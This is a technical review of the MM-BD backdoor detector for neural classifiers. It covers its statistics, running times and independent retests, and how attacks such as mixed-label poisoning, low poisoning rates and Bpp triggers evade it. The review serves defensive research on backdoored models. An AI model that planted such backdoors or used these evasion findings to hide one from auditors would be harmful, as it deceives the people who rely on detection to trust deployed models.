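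Gradient ascent needs inputs that can change by small amounts, such as pixel brightness, the values of a sound recording or the coordinates of a three-dimensional point cloud. Wang and colleagues applied MM-BD to sound recordings and point clouds. Words can't change by small amounts, because there are no intermediate values between, for example, "film" and "movie".

Language models convert each word or word fragment into a list of numbers, which a search could adjust. But the adjusted numbers may not correspond to any real word, and replacing them with those of the nearest word can change the margin considerably. The search might therefore find a very large margin that no text a user could type would produce.

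Wang and colleagues suggest replacing gradient-based search with another method, such as a genetic algorithm. This would keep a pool of candidate texts, randomly change and combine them, and retain those with the largest margins. It needs only the model's logits, but a vocabulary of 30,000 words allows about 10⁸⁹ sequences of 20 words.

### Running times

Wang and colleagues found that inspecting a CIFAR-10 model on a single RTX 3090, a gaming graphics card, took an average of 27 seconds with MM-BD and 308 seconds with Neural Cleanse. Training such a model took 35 minutes. The table also includes ABS, a detector that artificially stimulates neurons, and GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs.

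| Dataset | Classes | MM-BD | ABS | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 27 s | 50 s | 308 s |
| GTSRB | 43 | 37 s | 93 s | 413 s |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 115 s | 235 s | 800 s |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 503 s | 819 s | 11,227 s |

MM-BD was 7 to 22 times as fast as Neural Cleanse. The largest difference was on TinyImageNet, where MM-BD took about 8 minutes and Neural Cleanse took 3 hours. One likely reason is that each trigger Neural Cleanse reconstructs has to work on a whole set of clean images, while MM-BD adjusts one image at a time. MM-BD was only 1.6 to 2.5 times as fast as ABS.

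The number of searches grows in proportion to the number of classes, from 300 for CIFAR-10 to 6,000 for TinyImageNet. PT-RED scales worse because it examines every pair of source and target classes, which means 90 pairs for CIFAR-10 and 39,800 for TinyImageNet. Wang and colleagues had to simplify it for the datasets with more classes. Another detector, META, learns from many clean and backdoored models that the defender must first train. Preparing META for CIFAR-10 took 32 hours, but it could then inspect a model almost instantly.

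MM-BD is fast enough for a defender to run several times. Five full runs on a CIFAR-10 model would take a little over two minutes. Keeping each class's largest margin across all five would amount to 150 starts per class. If one start in fifty can reach a peak, the chance of missing that peak would fall from 55% with one run to about 5% with five.

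## Deciding whether the largest margin is abnormal

Even in a clean model, some class has the largest maximum margin, so the detector has to test whether that margin is abnormally large. Wang and colleagues compare it with the other classes' maximum margins in the same model, because the scale of the margins differs between networks and a fixed cutoff would not work. They took the test from PT-RED, a detector that three of them developed earlier.

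### From margins to a p-value

Let $K$ be the number of classes and $r_{\max}$ the largest of the $K$ maximum margins. MM-BD sets $r_{\max}$ aside and fits a Gamma distribution to the other $K-1$ margins. A Gamma distribution covers only positive values and has a long right tail, and two parameters determine its shape and scale. The fitted curve serves as the null distribution, which is the distribution of maximum margins expected for classes without a backdoor. If $H_0(r)$ is the probability that a margin drawn from it is at most $r$, the p-value is

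$$p = 1 - H_0(r_{\max})^{K-1}$$

The power term is the chance that $K-1$ independent draws all stay below $r_{\max}$, so $p$ is the chance that at least one of them reaches it. MM-BD flags the model if $p$ is below 0.05 and names the class with the largest margin as the target.

Suppose a model has ten classes and $H_0(r_{\max})$ is 0.99, so a single draw would reach $r_{\max}$ only 1% of the time. The probability that at least one of nine draws reaches it is $p$ = 1 − 0.99⁹, or about 0.086, so the detector does not flag the model. If $H_0(r_{\max})$ is 0.999, $p$ is about 0.009 and the detector flags it. With ten classes, the detector flags a model when $H_0(r_{\max})$ is above about 0.9943. With 200 classes, this threshold rises to 0.9997 because a large margin is more likely to arise by chance.

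Suppose deer has a maximum margin of 52, truck has 46, and the other eight classes have 36, 38, 39, 40, 41, 42, 43 and 44. A Gamma distribution fitted to the nine margins other than deer's gives a $p$ of about 0.002, so the detector flags deer as the target class. If truck's margin were 51, the fitted distribution would be wider and $p$ would be about 0.06. The detector would then classify the model as clean, even though deer's margin would still be 52.

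Including the largest margin in the fit would also widen the distribution, making a backdoor harder to detect. *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2019), which introduced PT-RED, reports this effect on three groups of 25 backdoored CIFAR-10 models. Fitting the null distribution to all the statistics, instead of leaving out the largest ones, lowered the detection rate from 92–100% to 44–52%.

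### Fitting a distribution to nine points

PT-RED examines pairs of classes, so it has 90 statistics for CIFAR-10 and uses 81 of them in the fit. MM-BD uses only nine ($K-1$), although Xiang and colleagues had themselves criticised Neural Cleanse for relying on $K-1$ null values, which they thought could make its verdicts unreliable.

Nine points can show roughly where the null distribution is centred and how wide it is. But the verdict depends on the part of that distribution beyond the 99.4th percentile, where there are usually no points, so the probabilities there come from the assumed Gamma shape. Xiang and colleagues say that other one-tailed distributions, such as the exponential or the inverse Gaussian, could replace the Gamma. Nine points give little basis for choosing between these distributions, though they can assign quite different probabilities to the same extreme margin.

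A threshold of 0.05 should produce false alarms for 5% of clean models if $p$ is uniform for them, meaning that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The formula makes $p$ only approximately uniform, even when the null distribution is known exactly, although Wang and colleagues state that uniformity is easy to show. The exponent should be $K$ rather than $K-1$, because $r_{\max}$ is the largest of $K$ margins in a clean model. *L-RED* (2020), which also sets the largest statistic aside and fits a Gamma distribution to the rest, uses $K$. With ten classes, using $K-1$ raises the false-alarm rate only from 5% to 5.5%.

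The exponent $K-1$ does fit a related test in *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020). For each possible target class, that test leaves out the class's $K-1$ statistics (one per source class), whatever their size, and fits a distribution to the rest. It then calculates how likely the largest of the $K-1$ statistics would be under that distribution, and makes a further correction for picking the smallest of the $K$ resulting p-values.

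Removing the largest margin before fitting the null distribution causes a more serious error in MM-BD. In a clean model, that margin comes from the same distribution as the others, so removing it makes the margins look less spread out than they are. The fitted tail is then too thin, and the largest margin looks more abnormal than it is.

An idealised case shows how much this can matter. Suppose the maximum margins of clean models are independent draws from an exponential distribution, the simplest kind of Gamma, and the detector has to estimate only their average. The false-alarm rates at a threshold of 0.05 are then:

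| Classes | False alarms if the null distribution is known | False alarms if it is fitted without the largest margin |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5% | 17% |
| 43 | 5.1% | 8% |
| 100 | 5.0% | 7% |
| 200 | 5.0% | 6% |

Real margins may not follow an exponential distribution, and a full Gamma fit estimates a second parameter, so these figures show only the direction and rough size of the error. The error is largest when there are few classes, because one missing value out of ten distorts the fit far more than one out of 200.

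Xiang and colleagues had warned against simply fitting the null distribution to the smallest statistics. Some of the larger statistics left out may come from classes without a backdoor, so the null distribution may extend into their range. PT-RED therefore fits a conditional distribution, treating the smaller statistics as draws known to lie below a cutoff, and infers the full distribution from it. Wang and colleagues describe no such correction for MM-BD.

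A poor fit can also produce too few false alarms. The main version of PT-RED flagged none of 25 clean models even at a threshold of 0.2, where uniform p-values would have produced about five false alarms. Xiang and colleagues explain that fewer of the clean models' statistics fell in the right tail than expected under a Gamma distribution.

### Multiplying all the logits by a constant

Because the test compares margins within one model, it does not depend on their overall size. If every logit is multiplied by a positive constant $a$, so is every margin. The fitted Gamma distribution stretches by the same factor, with its shape unchanged. If $H_0'$ is the new fit, then

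$$H_0'(a\,r_{\max}) = H_0(r_{\max})$$

and $p$ stays the same. Doubling the logits in the deer example would turn deer's margin of 52 into 104 and truck's 46 into 92, and $p$ would still be about 0.002. This assumes that the search finds the same images. Its stopping rule depends on relative changes, so rescaling does not affect it, but doubling the logits also doubles the gradient, and the step size would have to be halved to compensate.

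This property helps explain why MM-BD still caught all five backdoored models that Wang and colleagues trained with differential privacy, although the margins of every class had shrunk considerably. A cutoff based on the margins of models trained without differential privacy might have missed these backdoored models. Differential privacy does more than rescale the logits, so this property did not guarantee the result. The target class's margin evidently remained large relative to the others. The experiment included no clean models trained with differential privacy, so it did not measure how often MM-BD raises false alarms on them.

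### Choosing the threshold

A lower threshold reduces false alarms but misses more backdoors. Wang and colleagues tried four thresholds on their CIFAR-10 models, of which 30 were clean and 300 had backdoors of various kinds.

| Threshold for $p$ | Clean models flagged | Backdoored models caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 11.3% | 91.3% |
| 0.02 | 11.3% | 88.0% |
| 0.01 | 6.7% | 85.3% |
| 0.005 | 0% | 82.3% |

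The 11.3% figure is probably a misprint, since no whole number of models out of 30 gives that percentage. Wang and colleagues report elsewhere that 86.7% of the clean models passed at a threshold of 0.05, so four of the 30, or 13.3%, were flagged.

Both figures are more than double the nominal 5%, and the excess is clearer at 0.02. If $p$ were uniform, three or more of 30 clean models would have $p$ below 0.02 only about 2% of the time. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the nominal rate can be wrong when the estimated null distribution is inaccurate, and they cite the nine margins available for CIFAR-10.

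Lowering the threshold to 0.005 removed every false alarm in this sample but reduced the detection rate by nine percentage points. Even if the true false-alarm rate were nearly 10%, though, a sample of 30 clean models would contain no false alarms about 5% of the time. A defender without clean models also cannot check which threshold gives an acceptable false-alarm rate for a new dataset or network design. The choice depends partly on what happens after an alarm. Someone who can easily get another model may accept more false alarms than someone who would have to train a replacement.

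Reviewers of *MM-BD* said its false-alarm rate was relatively high on datasets with few classes but not a problem on those with many. In the original tests, MM-BD flagged none of 30 clean CIFAR-100 models and none of 10 clean TinyImageNet models. In a 2025 retest by Yang and colleagues, however, it flagged clean models in 14% of runs on CIFAR-10, 24% on the traffic signs of GTSRB and 22% on a 40-class subset of TinyImageNet. GTSRB has 43 classes, so having too few margins to fit cannot be the only cause of false alarms.

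### Clean models with one unusually large margin

A small $p$ means one class's margin is unusually large compared with the others, but a backdoor is only one possible reason. In the deer example, $p$ would be 0.002 whether deer's margin of 52 came from a trigger or from something distinctive about real deer.

One cause of false alarms is severe class imbalance, which can make a network overconfident about the largest class. Wang and colleagues tested this on clean CIFAR-10 models by keeping 1,000 training images in each of the other nine classes and increasing the number of trucks. They trained some models normally and others with reweighted sampling, which compensates by showing the network images from small classes more often. MM-BD tolerated moderate imbalance but raised false alarms when the imbalance became severe. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so trucks could outnumber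 any other class by at most five to one. Wang and colleagues suggest that imbalance may also explain the false alarms on GTSRB.

The four MM-BD researchers argue that developers often correct for class imbalance during training, and that severe imbalance harms a classifier anyway. Three of them develop the second point in *Post-Training Overfitting Mitigation in DNN Classifiers* (Wang, Miller and Kesidis, 2023), which treats class imbalance and excessively long training as non-malicious causes of overfitting. Both noticeably lower accuracy on new data, whereas an attacker needs the backdoored model to remain accurate so that people will use it. Poor accuracy on rare classes could therefore help a defender recognise a false alarm, but checking it requires labelled test images, which MM-BD's defender may not have. Some tasks, such as detecting fraud or rare diseases, are also naturally unbalanced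 because there are few positive cases.

Imbalance cannot explain every large margin, since the target class also stood out in the backdoored model trained on balanced data. That model's margin was clearly an outlier, but the exact value of its $p$, 2.7 × 10⁻⁷, means little because nine points are too few to establish a probability that small.

Unusually uniform features can also give a class a large margin. A given type of traffic sign has nearly the same design in every photograph, and a network can learn that design much as it learns a trigger. This may contribute to the false alarms on GTSRB. MM-BD flagged two of ten clean models for three-dimensional point clouds, but none of ten for spoken commands. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two false alarms may be due to intrinsic backdoors, which no attacker planted.

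The same features can hide a real backdoor. If truck is a distinctive class and deer is the target, truck's large margin is used to fit the null distribution and widens it, as in the example where raising truck's margin from 46 to 51 changed the verdict. If truck's margin exceeds deer's, the detector sets truck's margin aside instead and may name the wrong class. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but makes the detector more likely to miss these backdoors. Yang and colleagues therefore suppress each class's ordinary features during the search.

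Someone who controls training can also create a large margin without planting any backdoor. Wang and colleagues trained a clean CIFAR-10 model with an extra term in its loss that rewarded a large maximum margin for truck:

$$\text{loss} = \text{cross-entropy on clean images} - \beta \max_x m_{\text{truck}}(x)$$

With $\beta$ set to 10⁻⁵, the model's accuracy was 91.4%, about the same as that of ordinary clean models, but MM-BD flagged it with a $p$ of 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹, lower than for the backdoored model trained on balanced data. Checking the model's accuracy would not have revealed that the alarm was false. Wang and colleagues reply that an honest developer would have no reason to train a model this way. However, someone might do so dishonestly, for example to discredit the detector by making it flag harmless models.

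### Attacks that make every class a target

The test assumes at most one target class. With two targets, the second-largest margin stays in the fit and can mask the largest. In an all-to-all attack, every class is a target, so no margin comes from the null distribution. If such an attack doubled the maximum margin of every class, $p$ would be the same as for the clean model.

The margins themselves may still be larger than those in clean models. Wang and colleagues trained ten CIFAR-10 models in which every class was a backdoor target with its own patch and its own randomly assigned source class. They compared the 100 maximum margins from these models, one per class, with the 100 from ten clean models.

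To see how well a fixed cutoff could separate target classes from clean ones, they plotted the share of target classes above each possible cutoff against the share of clean classes above it. The area under this curve, up to a clean share of 25%, was 0.2470 out of a possible 0.25. Averaged over that range, a cutoff would therefore catch 98.8% of the target classes. The margins still distinguish the two groups, but the defender needs an outside reference to tell them apart.

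These rates are for individual classes, so they overstate how well a cutoff would work for whole models. If a cutoff flagged 1% of clean classes independently, about 10% of clean ten-class models would have at least one flagged class. Unlike the test, a fixed cutoff is also sensitive to the scale of the margins. For example, training with differential privacy could shrink a backdoored model's margins until they all fell below the cutoff.

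Calibrating the cutoff requires clean models for the same task, which MM-BD does not otherwise need. With enough of them, the defender would not need to assume a Gamma distribution either. Conformal prediction ranks a new model's score among the scores of known clean models, and $p$ is its rank from the top divided by the total number of models, including the new one. Xiang, Xiong and Li's *CBD* uses an adjustable form of this method in a detector that can guarantee detection under stated conditions. The basic version requires at least 19 clean models to reach $p = 0.05$, even when the new model's score is the highest.

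Calibration on clean models has worked well for *BARBIE* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025), a detector that does not use margins. BARBIE reconstructs internal representations typical of each class and measures how much of one has to be mixed into another to change the model's answer. It sets the normal range of these measurements using 60 clean models per dataset. On four datasets, it caught every model with an all-to-all attack that used input-dependent triggers, while flagging between 0.3% and 3.7% of clean models.

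The same experiments suggest that cutoffs do not transfer well between settings. Zhang and colleagues found that several other detectors performed extremely poorly with their published thresholds, so they recalibrated those detectors using both clean and backdoored models. MM-BD was not one of these detectors, but a fixed cutoff on its margins could also perform poorly on a new dataset or network design.

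## How often the test catches poisoning attacks

MM-BD's detection rate on CIFAR-10 ranges from 0% to 100%, depending on the trigger, the amount of poison, the number of source classes and the network. The first experiments produced only rates in the upper part of this range, partly because some of the attacks tested used far more poison than necessary.

### The first experiments

Wang and colleagues trained 30 clean models for each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB, and 30 backdoored models for each attack on these datasets. On TinyImageNet, where training takes much longer, they trained 10 clean models and 10 with a patch backdoor.

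On CIFAR-10 they tested five triggers, both with a single source class and with all nine other classes as sources.

| Trigger | Poisoned images | Detected, one source class | Detected, nine source classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-noise patch | 500 | 90.0% | 100% |
| Single-colour patch | 500 | 76.7% | 100% |
| One pixel | 1,000 | 83.3% | 100% |
| Blended patch | 1,000 | 86.7% | 100% |
| Chessboard | 2,000 | 86.7% | 90.0% |

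Every attack in the table succeeded more than 90% of the time. The detection rates are rough because each comes from only 30 models. For example, 76.7% means the test caught 23 of 30, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 59% to 88%.

The other datasets had too few images per class for attacks with a single source class. With many source classes, MM-BD detected 90% to 100% of the backdoored CIFAR-100 models in the main comparison and nine of the ten backdoored TinyImageNet models. On GTSRB, it detected every one-pixel and blended attack, but only 87% of the single-colour patch attacks and 73% of the chessboard attacks.

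No other detector in the comparison did well on all five triggers. Combining ABS and PT-RED, so that an alarm from either counted as a detection, caught 86% of the CIFAR-10 attacks on average, close to MM-BD's 91%. But the pair correctly identified only 67% of the clean models as clean, compared with 87% for MM-BD, and needed 100 clean images per class.

MM-BD also caught all ten backdoored models that Wang and colleagues trained to recognise spoken commands. The trigger replaced 40 of the 8,000 values in a recording. MM-BD caught only seven of ten backdoored models for three-dimensional point clouds, although the attack succeeded 99% of the time. The trigger in those models was a small cluster of extra points, like a ball carried by a pedestrian.

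### Detection and attack success

Wang and colleagues limit their claim to attacks with a sufficiently high success rate. A series of clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10 supports this limit.

| Poisoning rate | Attack success rate | Models detected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 11% | 1 of 10 |
| 1.5% | 65% | 6 of 10 |
| 6% | 88% | 8 of 10 |
| 25% | 94% | 10 of 10 |

The poisoning rates must be percentages of the target class, because clean-label attacks poison only that class, which makes up 10% of the training set. The test missed nine of the ten models in the first row, but this does little harm because the attack worked only 11% of the time. The four models it missed in the second row matter more, because their triggers still worked about two-thirds of the time.

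The series cannot establish that detection always rises with attack success, because the amount of poison also rises in every row. If detection did always rise with success, the backdoors that escaped would be the ones that hardly worked. But Yang and colleagues later tested a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10 with almost the same success rate as the third row, 88.5%, and MM-BD detected it in only 30% of runs. Results for three other clean-label attacks were just as uneven. MM-BD detected a trigger made of faint waves in 100% of runs, one that imitates reflections in glass in 76%, and Narcissus, which optimises a small distortion to resemble the target class internally, in 16%.

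### The least poison that works

Yang and colleagues used the lowest poisoning rate that still gave each attack a success rate of roughly 90%, because an attacker who wants to avoid detection has no reason to use more poison than necessary. As with the clean models, they ran MM-BD five times on each of ten models per attack, so every percentage below describes 50 runs but only ten models. Even if the detector misses all ten, its true detection rate could be as high as about 26%.

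The table shows their all-to-one attacks. The last trigger, Bpp, slightly reduces the number of colour levels in a picture and adds dithering, a fine pattern that disguises the loss.

| Trigger | Poisoning rate, CIFAR-10 | Attack success, CIFAR-10 | Detected, CIFAR-10 | Detected, GTSRB | Detected, TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.1% | 99.9% | 82% | 52% | 96% |
| Chessboard | 0.5% | 99.9% | 100% | 10% | 28% |
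| One pixel (four on TinyImageNet) | 0.5% | 91.3% | 100% | 60% | 94% |
| Blended patch | 5% | 96.9% | 98% | 78% | 100% |
| Warping | 5% | 84.5% | 90% | 88% | 100% |
| Input-dependent | 5% | 91.7% | 76% | 24% | 0% |
| Colour quantisation (Bpp) | 1% | 99.6% | 0% | 100% | 62% |

MM-BD missed every Bpp model on CIFAR-10, where the trigger almost always worked, but caught every Bpp model on GTSRB, where the trigger worked only 81% of the time. It caught every chessboard model on CIFAR-10 but very few on the other two datasets. No trigger in the table is inherently easy or hard to detect, and a defender cannot infer the detection rate on a new dataset from the rate on an old one.

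The success rates in the first four rows are probably reused from an earlier paper by Wang and colleagues. Both these rates and the clean accuracies match that paper's figures for the same attacks to two decimal places, even though all four poisoning rates differ. Separately trained models would almost never agree so closely. If the figures are reused, the success of these four attacks at the new poisoning rates is uncertain. The one-to-one results do not repeat earlier figures.

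Low poisoning rates weakened other detectors too. UNICORN and BTI-DBF, which try to reconstruct many kinds of triggers, detected 95% and 100% of patch attacks at a 5% poisoning rate in their original papers. Yang and colleagues measured detection rates of 54% and 72% at a 0.1% poisoning rate.

Raising the poisoning rate to 10% made four of the all-to-one attacks on CIFAR-10 easier for MM-BD to detect. The detection rate rose from 90% to 98% for warping, from 76% to 88% for input-dependent triggers, from 30% to 78% for the clean-label attack and from 0% to 66% for Bpp. Unlike the clean-label series, the Bpp result shows the effect of more poison separately from the effect of a more successful attack, because Bpp already succeeded 99.6% of the time at a poisoning rate of 1% and could barely improve. The extra poison evidently still enlarged the target class's margin, as it did in the two-dimensional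 toy problem.

Results on Bpp, warping and input-dependent triggers are imperfect evidence of how well the test catches attackers who can only poison data. The input-dependent attack trains its trigger generator together with the classifier, and the original Bpp attack used a special training procedure. Patches, chessboards, single pixels and blended patches require only altered training images.

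### Fewer source classes

Restricting the attack to one source class sharply lowered detection on CIFAR-10. MM-BD detected 66% of one-to-one patch attacks, 68% of one-pixel attacks, 52% of blended attacks and 32% of chessboard attacks. It detected 10% of input-dependent attacks and none of the warping or Bpp attacks. All of these attacks succeeded at least 87% of the time.

The warping attack gives the cleanest comparison because its poisoning rate was 5% both with a single source class and with all non-target classes as sources. MM-BD detected it in 90% of runs with all non-target classes as sources but in none with a single source class, even though the single-source attack had the higher success rate (91% against 84%).

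These results conflict with the claim by Wang and colleagues that MM-BD works for any number of source classes. Less poison in the retest explains part of the difference, since the patch attack used 0.1% instead of 1% and the chessboard attack used 0.2% instead of about 4%. It cannot explain all of it, because detection of the one-to-one blended attack fell from 87% to 52% with about 2% poison in both studies, and detection of the one-pixel attack fell from 83% to 68% with more poison in the retest (3% instead of 2%). Yang and colleagues also trained their models for 100 passes through the data instead of 60, and with only ten models per attack, chance may account for some of the gap.

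By contrast, PT-RED detected every one-to-one chessboard and one-pixel attack in the retest, probably because its pairwise search does not depend on the number of source classes.

*Model X-ray* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) varied the number of source classes directly, using patch attacks on CIFAR-10. It measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has 0.5. MM-BD's AUROC was 1.000 when all classes were sources, 0.571 with five, 0.006 with two and 0.081 with one. The last two values are far below 0.5 because nearly every backdoored model scored as less suspicious than the clean ones. Lowering the detection threshold would not help, because it would flag the clean models first. The study trained only ten models for each number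 of source classes, but an AUROC of 0.006 is very unlikely to be due to chance.

### Mixed labels

One-to-one attacks can cause many misclassifications outside the source class. In Yang and colleagues' patch attack on CIFAR-10, the model assigned 54% of patched images from non-source classes to the target class.

The mixed-label attack reduces these errors by adding triggered images with correct labels. For the patch on CIFAR-10, the attacker added about 50 such images, the same as the number of mislabelled ones. The attacker does not need access to the training process.

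The next table compares each attack with its mixed-label version. The CIFAR-10 attacks had one source class and the others had seven.

| Dataset and trigger | Collateral damage, ordinary | Collateral damage, mixed | Detected, ordinary | Detected, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, patch | 54% | 25% | 66% | 40% |
| CIFAR-10, chessboard | 58% | 24% | 32% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, one pixel | 36% | 4% | 68% | 20% |
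| CIFAR-10, blended | 42% | 6% | 52% | 12% |
| GTSRB, patch | 99% | 7% | 70% | 40% |
| GTSRB, chessboard | 16% | 1% | 18% | 10% |
| GTSRB, one pixel | 86% | 4% | 72% | 38% |
| GTSRB, blended | 11% | 2% | 52% | 68% |
| TinyImageNet, patch | 90% | 34% | 96% | 60% |
| TinyImageNet, chessboard | 91% | 25% | 18% | 0% |
| TinyImageNet, four pixels | 83% | 29% | 60% | 30% |
| TinyImageNet, blended | 83% | 20% | 50% | 46% |

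Detection fell in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The attacks remained as effective as before on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. For example, the success rate of the CIFAR-10 patch went from 92.2% to 92.1%, and that of the chessboard rose from 90.5% to 94.0%. On TinyImageNet, the mixed labels lowered the success rate from 91–99% to about 85%. Clean accuracy fell by about one percentage point on CIFAR-10.

The chessboard attack on CIFAR-10 is the clearest example of an effective backdoor that doesn't produce a margin large enough to detect. The attacker added the trigger to only about 200 images, half of them correctly labelled. The backdoor worked 94% of the time, and MM-BD missed it in all 50 runs.

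The attacker can also adjust the number of correctly labelled images. For the CIFAR-10 patch, adding 25 of them cut collateral damage from 54% to 29%, and adding 150 cut it to 12%, while the attack success rate stayed between 87% and 94%. Yang and colleagues did not run plain MM-BD on these attacks, but the version with their penalty on ordinary features detected fewer of them as more of these images were added.

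### Why mixed labels may shrink the margin

A plausible explanation is that the trigger comes to work only in combination with the source class's own features. This is an inference, since neither Yang and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues measured it directly.

Suppose cats are the source class and deer the target. In ordinary poisoning, no training examples limit how much weight the network gives the patch as evidence for deer. In a mixed-label attack, correctly labelled trucks and birds with the patch do limit it. To fit all the labels, the network has to use the patch as evidence for deer only when it appears on a cat.

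Such a combination raises the margin that MM-BD's search can find by less than an ordinary patch does. Suppose an ordinary patch adds 10 logits to deer's lead on any image. The search can then include the patch, leave out cat features and get the full 10. If the patch instead adds 10 only when cat features are present, and those features reduce deer's lead by 4, the combination adds at most 6. This doesn't weaken the attack, because every image that the attacker wants misclassified is a cat.

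If this is right, attacks with less collateral damage should be harder to detect. The 11 declines in the table are consistent with this, as is the one-to-one warping attack, which had 4% collateral damage and was never detected. Calculated from Yang and colleagues' figures, the correlation between collateral damage and detection is 0.72 across all 11 one-to-one attacks on CIFAR-10. Across eight seven-to-one attacks per dataset, it is 0.62 on GTSRB and 0.42 on TinyImageNet. These correlations rest on few attacks, and at least half of the attacks in each set are the ordinary and mixed versions of the same triggers.

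Several results do not fit this pattern. Detection of the blended trigger on GTSRB rose from 52% to 68% under mixed labels. The ordinary chessboard trigger on TinyImageNet misdirected 91% of images from non-source classes, so it hardly depended on source features. MM-BD still detected it in only 18% of runs. MM-BD never detected the all-to-one Bpp attack on CIFAR-10, which works on images from every class except the target.

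Dependence on source features therefore cannot be the only cause. Another may be the way the network stores the backdoor. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) compares the last layers of several backdoored CIFAR-10 models. In some, the target class had clearly larger weights than the other classes. In a model with a blended trigger, the target class instead had the largest bias, the constant added to a class's logit for every input. A Bpp model with the network design that Yang and colleagues used for Bpp showed no general increase in the target's weights. This would fit a backdoor that relies on many small adjustments and leaves the maximum margin ordinary, but the paper did not measure maximum margins.

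One could test this explanation directly by placing the trigger on source images, images from other classes and random noise, then comparing how much it raises the target class's margin. If the explanation holds, mixed labels should reduce the trigger's effect on noise much more than its effect on source images.

### Other networks and independent tests

Most of the CIFAR-10 results so far come from ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image-recognition network, or a close variant of it. Yang and colleagues also tried the patch attack on VGG-16, an older design, and on a vision transformer. MM-BD detected 68% of the ordinary attacks on VGG-16, about the same as on ResNet-18, but only 42% on the transformer. It detected none of the mixed-label attacks on either network, compared with 40% on ResNet-18. Yang and colleagues report no results for clean models of these two designs, so the false-alarm rates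 are unknown.

In their main experiments, Su and colleagues tested MM-BD against seven all-to-one attacks, with a default poisoning rate of 10%. Its average AUROC was 0.863 on CIFAR-10, 0.743 on GTSRB, 0.703 on CIFAR-100, and 0.207 on a ten-class selection of larger photographs classified by a vision transformer. They conclude that MM-BD does worse on larger networks, but each dataset had its own network, so the dataset may be responsible instead. All seven attacks on the transformer also share one set of 20 clean models, and if those models had unusual margins, all seven scores would be lower.

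The largest independent test gave much worse results. In *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) ran MM-BD on 1,350 backdoored models, most with a poisoning rate of 10%, and 232 clean models. They used MM-BD's official code but chose a new detection threshold for each combination of dataset and network. MM-BD detected 35.1% of the backdoored models and flagged 19.4% of the clean ones.

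If one in ten models in a public repository had a backdoor, the rates from the first CIFAR-10 experiments imply that about 43% of the models MM-BD flagged would be backdoored. The rates from Yu and colleagues imply about 17%. Both figures are slightly too low, because neither study counts backdoored models that MM-BD flagged with the wrong target class.

In the first experiments, MM-BD performed best on patches. Yu and colleagues later tested it on eight patches that differed in size, position and colour, and the results varied widely between networks.

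| Network | Detected, CIFAR-10 | Clean models flagged, CIFAR-10 | Detected, GTSRB | Clean models flagged, GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B3 | 87.5% | 15% | 42.5% | 20% |
| VGG-16 | 18.8% | 40% | 85.0% | 15% |
| GoogLeNet | 6.3% | 50% | 17.5% | 10% |
| ResNet-18 | 25.0% | 10% | 77.5% | 5% |
| PreActResNet-18 | 46.9% | 20% | 95.0% | 35% |

PreActResNet-18 was the only network in which MM-BD easily detected backdoors on both datasets, though less easily on CIFAR-10 than on GTSRB and with many false alarms. Detection also depended on the patch. On CIFAR-10, MM-BD found one of the eight patches in every network except GoogLeNet, but another in only 4 of 20 models.

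Higher poisoning rates did not reliably make backdoored models easier to detect. Yu and colleagues trained 16 models at each of three poisoning rates (1%, 5% and 10%) for each of three sizes of ResNet. On ResNet-18, MM-BD detected five models at 1%, four at 5% and one at 10%. On the larger ResNet-34, detections rose with the poisoning rate, from one to three to six. On ResNet-50, it detected three, eleven and nine, but it also flagged 19 of the 20 clean models, so those detections mean little.

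The results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 are hard to reconcile with the first experiments, where MM-BD caught every all-to-one patch attack at a poisoning rate of only 1%. The recalculated thresholds may explain part of the difference, as the ResNet-50 false alarms suggest. The training methods also differed, with Wang and colleagues using Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, and Yu and colleagues using plain stochastic gradient descent. If the large margin comes from overfitting, a method that fits the poisoned images less tightly would produce a smaller margin. But Su and colleagues trained their models with the same benchmark software as Yu and colleagues, and in their test MM-BD perfectly separated patch-attacked CIFAR-10 models from clean ones.

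None of these groups is neutral, since Yu and colleagues and Su and colleagues were presenting rival detectors, and Yang and colleagues were presenting an improved version of MM-BD. The Rayan AI Contest also asked entrants to tell clean models from backdoored ones. *No Trust Issues Here* (2025), a report on the winning entries, puts MM-BD's accuracy at about 60% before the entrants modified it. Attackers in the contest could influence training as well as poison data, so its models were probably harder to judge than those in the first experiments.

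## Removing a class's ordinary features before measuring its margin

MM-BD misses a backdoor when the trigger adds too little to the target class's margin, and it raises a false alarm when a clean class has unusually distinctive features. Yang and colleagues address both problems by making the search avoid a class's intrinsic features, a method they call class subspace orthogonalization (CSO). A target class's margin comes partly from the trigger and partly from its intrinsic features, while other classes' margins come only from their intrinsic features. When the search avoids these features, most classes should have small margins, and the target class should keep the part that comes from the trigger. CSO requires clean data, usually ten labelled images per class, from which the detector learns each class's intrinsic features.

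A maximum-margin detector without such data cannot distinguish a planted backdoor from an intrinsic one, such as the few pixels that separate two very simple classes. *Unsupervised Backdoor Detection and Mitigation for Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) reports this problem with its own detector in networks that process signals as brief pulses. Tuning how long the search ran raised accuracy to as much as 97% on a set of handwritten digits, but this required prior knowledge of the task.

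### Orthogonality in a linear classifier

Yang and colleagues derive the idea using a linear classifier and a detector that searches for each class's largest logit, $w_c \cdot x$. They consider only inputs of length 1, because otherwise doubling an input would double its logit. The largest logit is then the length of the weight vector $w_c$, and the input that produces it points in the direction of $w_c$.

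They assume that a clean class's weights are a sum of multiples of its own training images. The target class's weights also contain a multiple of $b$, an image with the trigger:

$$w_c = \sum_i \gamma_i x_i^{(c)} \qquad w_t = \sum_i \gamma_i x_i^{(t)} + \alpha b$$

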